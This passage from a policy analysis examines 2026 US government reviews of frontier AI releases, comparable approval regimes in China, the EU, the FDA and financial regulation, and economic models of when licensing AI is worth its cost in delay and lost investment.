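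Users also waited longer for the benefits of competition. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, but announced in July that it would keep the model in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from GPT-5.6, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi 3, made the original plan untenable.

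*Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, describing an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was fair for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late June, but both were on general sale within two weeks.

### Whether this is licensing

The export controls on Anthropic came close to a licence in the strict sense, because they made it unlawful for foreigners to gain access without the government's consent. OpenAI, however, was free to refuse the government's request, so the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the executive order as stopping short of formal licensing.

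Those who see the system as licensing in practice reply that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every later release, and notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only after the administration had reportedly given it "the green light". Critics of the system include people who usually disagree about regulation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an "informal" licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it a "de facto" one.

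The administration denies this. On the day Trump signed the order, David Sacks said that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Sacks was right that the order created no licence, but the clause he was referring to says only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory one. It leaves in place any powers the government already had, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

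The arrangement also lacks some of the protections that usually come with a licence. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and when to expect an answer. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet and no deadline for a decision, and the executive order says it gives nobody rights they can enforce in court. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

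### The August framework

Officials finished the detailed framework for voluntary reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August and went through it with leading AI companies three days later. They had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

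The White House framework reportedly covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reports that the framework will probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might escape it. American open-weight models are exempt, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that they could face review later if their capabilities jump.

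This reverses the usual worry about entry barriers, because the burden falls on the leading companies and their followers are exempt. A trailing company with an open-weight model can release it as soon as it is ready, while OpenAI may wait a month. The exemption makes less sense as a safety measure, because releasing open weights is irreversible. It also leaves the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most uncovered.

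Two reported details suggest the review could delay the leading developers more than its 30-day length implies. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, so the review would overlap less with the developer's own tests and add more to the schedule. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. If they can't use it to help build the next one, the delays will accumulate. How strict the limits are is unclear.

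### What unwritten rules cost outsiders

The framework reportedly doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". OpenAI can ask officials what these terms mean, but a smaller company with a closed model may not know whom to ask. Semafor reports industry concern that firms that weren't briefed may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

Suppose a start-up has enough money to last 60 days after it finishes its first model. A 30-day review is unlikely to put the company out of business if it knows about the review beforehand, because it can raise more money or submit the model early. The same review is likely to do so if the company learns on launch day that officials consider the model covered, because it loses half its remaining time and its investors may lose confidence.

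Even exempt companies may lose customers. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), some people in the industry said customers might prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". Others thought the exemption would help companies catch up. The first worry is reasonable because websites favoured the largest suppliers after the GDPR, but nobody has yet shown that AI customers are doing the same.

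Access to officials may also decide who becomes a trusted partner. The order gives no criteria, and the law firm A&O Shearman, cited by Just Security, advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances. Just Security expects such a system to suit the leading developers, who can shape official decisions in private. Yet even companies with good access were nervous in June, when industry representatives said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

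All the documented delays so far have fallen on leading developers. Harm to smaller firms is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of predictions and anonymous complaints. No small developer has been reported to have given up or run out of money because of the review, though a founder who quietly dropped a plan would not appear in the news.

### China's approval rule

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Research and internal use are exempt, so a developer can train a model and use it in-house without approval.

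The assessment mostly covers what a model may say. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer 90% of that sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A company can prepare for this test because it knows the pass marks in advance.

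The regulator had registered 64 services by the end of 2023, 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025. It doesn't publish waiting times or refusals, but lawyers who handle applications generally report waits of several months. The search company Baidu had one of the longer early waits. It unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Most of that time passed before the rules took effect, while companies waited to learn what the rules would require.

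The approval requirement has not prevented entry. DeepSeek was founded a month before the rules took effect and went on to train some of the best open-weight models in the world. But many registered services are minor products, and the total doesn't show how many more there would have been without the rule. The rule alone doesn't explain the absence of American chatbots, since OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to serve China.

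China's experience shows that a regulator can process hundreds of applications if its test is standardised. It is less informative about a licence meant to prevent catastrophe, because checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects is much easier than finding out whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Late launches in the European Union

Several well-known AI products reached the EU long after their first release:

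| Product | First release | EU release | Gap | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | Unclear |

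Other laws explain most of the delays better than the AI Act does, though people often blame the Act. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after all four products had arrived, and it doesn't require those developers to get approval before release. Some companies may still have held back in anticipation of the Act.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said in June 2023 that the company had not given it enough information about Bard. Yet Bard had been available since March in Britain, which kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. How the regulator applied the law therefore mattered more than its wording. In June 2024 the Irish regulator also asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts, and Meta put off its assistant's launch in Europe. The assistant arrived there 18 months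 after its launch elsewhere, but only the last nine months followed the request, so Meta's own plans may explain the earlier delay.

Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to make some products work with those of rivals. Apple offered the same features in the EU on Macs, where those requirements did not apply. This is good evidence that the law, or Apple's dispute with it, delayed the iPhone version. Most Europeans lost less than five months of use, because Apple did not release the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions until spring 2025.

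OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply, so that law can't be the whole explanation. Meta's decision to withhold its image-and-text models in 2024 is even harder to attribute to a particular law, because the company complained about European regulation in general. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU.

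### Measuring entry and investment

None of these events yet provides a good comparison between developers who faced a control and similar ones who did not. Anthropic's 19 days and OpenAI's 13 are accurate measures of delay, but effects on investment are harder to isolate because investors had many other reasons to be optimistic or worried about AI in the summer of 2026. If a founder abandoned a start-up in June, that would not show up in the data for months, if at all.

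Because open-weight models are exempt, researchers might eventually be able to use a difference-in-differences study to compare investment in American developers of open and closed models before and after August 2026, but the study would have serious problems. Developers can switch from closed to open models to avoid review, the dispute over restricting open weights affected investors at about the same time, and researchers cannot tell which closed models are covered because the government's threshold is secret. Publishing the threshold would help both researchers and applicants.

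## Fast tracks, sandboxes and size exemptions

The exemption for American open-weight models frees some developers from review altogether. Regulators in other industries have more often tried to make permission quicker or cheaper for certain applicants. A fast track shortens the wait. A sandbox lets a company try its product on real customers before it has full permission, which helps it raise money. A size exemption spares small firms a fixed cost. All three may reduce safety somewhat.

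### Breakthrough drugs

In 2012, Congress created the "breakthrough therapy" designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and look much better than existing treatments in early trials. Senior FDA staff help the company plan its remaining trials, for example by agreeing on which patients to include and which results to measure. The drug must still meet the usual standard for approval.

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, matched 60 designated drugs with 23 similar ones from before the programme that would probably have qualified. They matched drugs without the designation to earlier ones in the same way, to allow for general trends in drug development. The designation cut the time between the start of the final trials and the application for approval by 23%, or about a year. Companies with little experience of bringing drugs to market gained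 most. A follow-up by Stern (2024), which used comparison drugs chosen by FDA experts, found that the designation cut late-stage development time by 30%. These results fit Stern's earlier finding that makers of new devices lose time because nobody has settled what they must test.

Reports of side effects per patient did not detectably increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 20%. But Chandra and colleagues counted only reports from a drug's first six months on sale, and Vioxx was sold for five years. The final trials also became less rigorous. They were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Some of the time saved probably came from collecting weaker evidence, although simpler trials can be enough when doctors know how a disease normally progresses.

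An AI regulator could copy the early advice by agreeing on tests with a developer before training begins. It should be more careful about copying the way the FDA chooses drugs for the programme, because the AI model that improves most on its predecessors is the one whose abilities the regulator knows least about. The FDA also received no extra money for the programme, so senior staff had to take time from other work. A small AI office might be unable to spare that time.

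### Approval before the evidence is complete

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which dates from 1992, lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as less HIV in the blood or a smaller tumour. The company must then confirm that patients actually benefit. Beaver, Howie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 93 cancer approvals in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval*. In 51 cases the company had confirmed the benefit, typically 3.4 years after approval, which is roughly how much sooner patients got the drug.

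Many other drugs did not live up to their early promise. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Companies had withdrawn ten, and only 20 had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better. Some patients therefore spent years taking drugs that did little for them.

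A programme that approves drugs early, on condition that testing continues, depends on being able to take them off the market. An AI regulator could therefore allow early release on similar terms only for models that developers keep on their own computers, where they can still be withdrawn.

### Automatic approval

A deadline protects applicants from a slow regulator. Under the strictest kind, an application is approved automatically if the regulator misses the deadline. The 1938 drug law worked this way, so Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

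Suppose an AI office can properly examine 20 models a year and receives 24. Four developers would have to wait under an ordinary licence, but under automatic approval four models would be released without proper examination. Those are likely to be the most complicated models, because they take longest to review. A developer with something to hide could also apply during a busy month or submit more documents than the examiners can review.

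Even an ordinary deadline may lead to hasty decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA economists disputed the data. If the finding holds, it is worrying for AI, because a regulator can correct a hasty drug approval but nobody can recall published weights. A safer penalty for a late review would be to refund the developer's fee, or to let the developer offer the model only through its own servers until the review ends.

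### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms that entered it then raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not, and became 50% more likely to raise any capital.

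However, the regulator looked for promising ideas when it chose participants, and such firms might have attracted investors anyway. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing early participants with firms the regulator admitted later, since both groups had passed its selection. But a firm may apply just when its product is ready and investors are becoming interested, and the comparison can't fully remove that effect.

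The extra capital that sandbox participants raise may not increase total investment. If investors treat admission as a seal of approval, a participant may raise $1 million that would otherwise have gone to an equally good firm that the regulator turned away. The sandbox would then create a small entry barrier for the firms it rejects.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but an amendment this year extended it. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. Small companies get priority access. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith faces no fines from the regulator, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Most of the sandboxes are too new for a study like the British one, and they are designed mainly for particular applications, such as medical or hiring software,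 rather than for training frontier models.

Capping the number of customers limits the damage from a bad loan product, but it is much less effective for a model that could help build a biological weapon, because one malicious user would be enough. A sandbox for such a model would require vetting every user and securing the weights.

### The JOBS Act

The JOBS Act of 2012 relaxed American rules for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Those with annual revenue below $1 billion could skip the auditor's test of internal controls for up to five years. They could also show regulators their draft plans confidentially and sound out large investors before committing to the sale.

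Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the Act led to 21 more IPOs a year, a 25% increase, after allowing for market conditions. Biotechnology and drug companies responded most. They have a lot to lose if competitors read about their research, so secrecy may have mattered more to them than cheaper audits.

A 25% increase from a very low base is still a small number of companies, so it can be consistent with the finding by Ewens and colleagues that regulatory costs explain only 7.4% of the decline in companies going public. Lighter rules led some additional companies to go public, but not enough to reverse the decline. They also left investors with less information about the companies they were investing in.

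The five-year limit is useful for AI policy because a new developer could get established before paying the full cost of a licence. But a developer's age is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all trained some of the world's best models within a few years of starting.

### Computing thresholds and California's law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to disclose information rather than get permission, but a licensing law could use its size tests to decide whom to cover. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it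 and report serious incidents. A developer that meets only the computing test publishes a much simpler report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The revenue test protects a start-up that spends heavily on training before it has many customers. Both tests also give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports this worry, and the bunching under Sarbanes-Oxley supports it. A company can't easily get under the revenue threshold by splitting itself in two, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the law defines affiliates as businesses under common control.

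The computing test already works badly. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that these figures include later training as well as the first stage. One participant there guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above that threshold.

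If that guess is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company but doesn't require a release report for most of its models. A licence with the same threshold would let Anthropic release most of them without review, although it is one of the companies that supporters of licensing most want to cover. The disclosure also suggests that outside estimates have been too high, and Epoch AI's count of models above 10^26 depends on those estimates.

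Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives 16 months as the doubling time for training efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about four and a half years, or in just over two if efficiency doubled every eight months. The law's threshold still covers older, less efficient models that may be less dangerous. SB 53 requires a state agency to report annually, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need changing.

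Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from the company, now circulating in Congress, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

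David Sacks objects that a 10^25 threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. He says the threshold is about 100 times below the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold, so his figure is wrong for them. But he is right to worry about start-ups, because a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million at Denain and Wu's middle estimate, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The rule would exempt such a start-up only if the law kept a separate test of the developer's size and defined "large" strictly.

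### Covering developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes dropping the computing test and regulating the companies at the frontier. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper compares this to banking, where the danger depends on how a firm behaves from day to day, whereas a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

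They give three main reasons. First, training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics because it spent more time working through each question, yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and the group is not necessarily safer than one large model.

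Second, lawyers would struggle to define which computation counts. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations. The run crashes three-quarters of the way through, and engineers restart it from the halfway point. They repeat a quarter of the work, which brings the total to 1.125 × 10^26. Whether the model needs a licence depends on whether the repeated work counts. Similar questions arise over computation that produces training data, and over models that go on learning after release.

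Some dangers do not come from a particular model, so a rule about models would not cover them. For example, a foreign government might steal a company's powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't think the law should cover models based on whether they have dangerous abilities. Developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, and the public depends on developers to find them.

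The spending test does better than the computing test on this year's evidence. Anthropic spends many times $1 billion a year on computing, so the rule would cover it however efficiently it trained each model. Z.ai and MiniMax spend far less on computing, so neither would come close to the line unless its other research spending was very large. Companies might try to hide their spending in subsidiaries, but this would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers, and courts and bank regulators have long treated related companies as one.

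The more serious objection is that companies spending far less may also build dangerous models. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's computing threshold in 2025 even though government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar American ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for the risks from models behind the frontier.

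A law could cover only companies that spend above a set amount and still require them to get approval for each model, rather than one licence for the whole company. This would spare small companies the cost of licensing but would not shorten the wait for large ones.

### Private certifiers

Ball also proposed a way to avoid a single slow regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the government would authorise several private bodies to check developers' safety practices. Developers could choose whether to take part, and people couldn't sue a certified developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer facing a six-month queue at one could go to another.

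It could also go to the most lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a similar problem in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants polluted less.

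The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It does suggest that certifiers need not be lenient if their clients can't choose or reward them. But Ball's system relies on clients' choice to keep certifiers quick and cheap. Although his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, there are about five frontier laboratories, so a certifier could lose a fifth of its market over one strict judgement. Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use outside verification organisations, so it faces part of this problem even though the government would keep the final decision.

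The protection from lawsuits may also weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. Rogers found that injuries fell after makers of some medical devices lost a similar defence. A certified AI developer would gain such a defence, so its certifier would have to be strict enough to make up for the weaker threat of being sued.

### Three developers under the same licence

Suppose a country introduces a licence for each new model that costs $50 million and takes 90 days. Three hypothetical developers want to release models:

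- Aster has five employees and trains with 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $2 million.
- Birch publishes its weights. It trains with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $200 million a year and spends $500 million a year on research and development.
- Cedar is a leading laboratory. It trains its newest model with 8 × 10^25 operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion on research and development.

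| Device | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early advice that cuts the wait by 23% | Still can't afford the licence | Saves three weeks | Saves three weeks |
| Automatic approval after 90 days | Still can't afford the licence | Might publish unexamined weights for good | Might release an unexamined model but could withdraw it |
| Free sandbox with vetted users | Can show investors a working product | Can't publish its weights during the trial | Gains little |
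| Licence only above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Licence only above 10^25 operations | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Licence only above $1 billion of research spending | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Choice of private certifiers | Needs a cheap one | No certifier can monitor how people use its model | Can look for a lenient one |

The spending test looks best for entry because it covers Cedar and exempts both smaller companies. Whether it is also safe depends on what those companies can build.

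Suppose Cedar's new model could help a terrorist cause a pandemic, and the regulator refuses to license it. At Denain and Wu's prices, Cedar spent about $180 million on the final run, while Birch can spend about $68 million. If the cost of training a model with given abilities halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib's cited estimate has it, Birch can afford an equally dangerous model in 11 months and Aster in a little over four years. Ball expects costs to fall faster, by a factor of ten in about a year. At that rate, Birch can afford the model in five months and Aster in less than two years.

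In practice, Aster would not have to wait that long. Once Birch published its weights, anyone could download them and remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Exempting Birch would then defeat the purpose of refusing Cedar. The government could extend the licence to Birch, but the $50 million fee would add nearly three-quarters to the cost of its training run and might drive it out of business. An exemption therefore protects entry with little loss of safety only until the exempt companies can build dangerous models, which in this example takes between five and 11 months.

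A government could use that time to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. They doubt that strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would work for long without close cooperation between countries.

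## How indirect costs raise the probability needed to justify licensing

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year without licensing, L the loss if it happens, and e the licence's efficacy (the share of the risk it removes). The licence then prevents an average loss of p × e × L a year. Setting this equal to C, the full yearly cost, gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (e × L)

The probability needed to justify licensing rises in proportion to the cost. If a licence has direct costs of $1 billion and indirect costs of $4 billion, an estimate of that probability based on the direct costs alone will be a fifth of the correct figure.

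### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans and the licence removes 10% of the risk. Economists usually value a life by what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) says American agencies use values of $10 million or more. At $13 million each, 340 million lives come to about $4.4 quadrillion.

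The table compares this loss with two smaller ones. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, a loss of about $17 trillion at the same value per life.

| Full yearly cost of the licence | All Americans die | As deadly as Covid-19 | $1 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (direct cost only) | 1 in 440,000 | 0.06% | 1% |
| $101 billion | 1 in 4,400 | 6% | Never worthwhile |
| $1,001 billion | 1 in 440 | 59% | Never worthwhile |

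An extinction risk of 1 in 440 a year, or about 2% over ten years, is enough to justify even the most expensive licence. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who expects a risk of that size within a decade or two would favour the licence at any cost in the table, provided it removed 10% of the risk.

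Indirect costs matter much more for smaller disasters. Even if a $1 trillion disaster were certain to happen every year, removing 10% of the risk would save only $100 billion a year on average. Licensing that costs $101 billion a year would therefore not be worthwhile at any probability, but someone who counted only the direct cost would approve it at a probability of 1%.

The $4.4 quadrillion is about 150 times what Americans produce in a year, so they could never pay it. It extrapolates from what people pay to avoid small personal risks, and the extrapolation may not hold for the death of everyone. The figure also leaves out people not yet born. In one case, Jones gives future generations a modest weight, which triples the estimated loss from extinction and would cut the break-even probability by two-thirds.

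### When delay costs lives

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of these deaths and licensing delays it by three months, 7.5 million people die who would otherwise have lived. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that its probability without licensing is p, and that licensing reduces this probability by a tenth. Licensing then saves p × 800 million lives on average. The break-even value of p is 7.5 million divided by 800 million, or about 0.9%. Because the delay happens only once, this is the total probability over the whole period that the licence covers, not a yearly probability.

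Counting years of life instead of lives would lower the break-even probability to about 0.2% if AI gave each person it saved ten more years and the catastrophe took 40 from each victim. The probability would also fall if clinical trials were already holding up new treatments, because a three-month wait for the model might then delay the treatments by less than three months.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the lives lost to delay can justify accepting very large risks. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once would raise life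 expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, but a licence only postpones the launch. The timing tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are more relevant. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best course is to launch immediately when the risk is 5%, wait eight months when it is 20%, and wait over nine years when it is 50%. It follows from Bostrom's assumptions that waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

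g × x > m × (1 − x)

where x is the current risk, g is the share of it that safety work removes each year, and m is the yearly death rate.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m, at 2.5% because he assumes that it stays constant. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year. He puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are at an age when few die, and it will rise as they get older. The tables therefore show about three times as many deaths from a short delay as would occur. With the actual death rate and g at 10%, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above roughly 7%, compared with roughly 20% on Bostrom's assumption.

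Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations would wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a few months' delay would hardly affect them. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher ones, which is a reason not to leave the timing to developers.

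In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his scenarios, once the system exists and researchers can test it directly, and he says his analysis does not by itself imply a policy.

### The case for heavy spending against small risks

Starting from ordinary values of life, Jones reaches a very different conclusion. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk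 to 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best amount falls to zero if the risk is a tenth of his main assumption, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

A cost of $101 billion a year is about a third of 1% of American GDP. If the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years and each life is valued at $13 million, a licence at that cost has to remove only 2.3% of the risk to break even. It would still be a poor choice if spending the same amount on safety research would remove more of the risk.

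Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate the largest risk of immediate extinction that would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. The estimate is 0.28% in their main case, where AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and benefits count 3% less for each year they are postponed.

That answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being from consumption C by

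(C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The acceptable risk is then 45%. When θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so growth can add only a limited amount. The acceptable risk is 0.28% when θ is 1.5, their preferred value, and about 0.001% when θ is 2.

The acceptable risk also depends on the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. The figures behind the 0.28% estimate imply a level of about one 47,000th of today's consumption, or just over $1 a year for an average American. On that assumption, people today already have over 99% of the well-being they could ever have, so growth can add almost nothing. If the level were instead about $1,200 a year, the same formulas would give an acceptable risk of about 9%.

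Growiec and Prettner differ from Bostrom mainly in what they count as the benefit of AI. Their estimates count extra consumption, while Bostrom counts extra years of life. A rich person gains little from another dollar but may gain a lot from another healthy year. Jones found in 2024 that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A licence that delays a better office assistant is therefore much easier to justify than one that delays a cure for cancer by the same number of months.

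### When delay fails to reduce risk

Licensing could also make a catastrophe more likely by slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes between the danger of each month that a powerful model is in use and the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so people are exposed to the existing models for longer, while the advances remain as dangerous as before. Delay reduces risk only if researchers use the time to make later models safer, or if it lets developers pass through the most dangerous stages faster.

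Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as judgments rather than measurements. They cover the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months and has a 75% risk of catastrophe.

One rule in the model cuts the share of computing that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which lengthens the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes developers use older models for their AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows them most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. Efficacy is negative in both cases, so no probability of catastrophe could justify either rule.

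When safety research does work, the value of another month of it is

m × A − w

where m is the rate at which the research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending the month with the current model. Gan measures danger by a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month at the start removes 0.117 of that hazard. By month 16, another month does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and few advances remain for the research to protect.

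A licence to release a model makes the developer wait after a dangerous model already exists. If staff can use the model during the review, some of the danger continues. Bostrom thinks this is still a good time to pause, because researchers learn most from the finished system. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause is best at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. But if half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later models, the best time to start the pause moves to the ninth month. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger or how well its results carry over to later models.

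The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. It judges this would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, an efficacy of 47%. At that efficacy, the break-even probabilities in the worked example would be just over a fifth as high.

### How indirect costs change efficacy

Cost and efficacy often change together. If a fifth of development moves out of the regulator's reach, along with a fifth of the risk, efficacy falls from 10% to 8%. The break-even probability for extinction then rises by a quarter, from 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 3,500 for the $101 billion licence. Any loss of work and investment raises it further. Efficacy would fall more if the developers who left were the most reckless, and Bostrom warns that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

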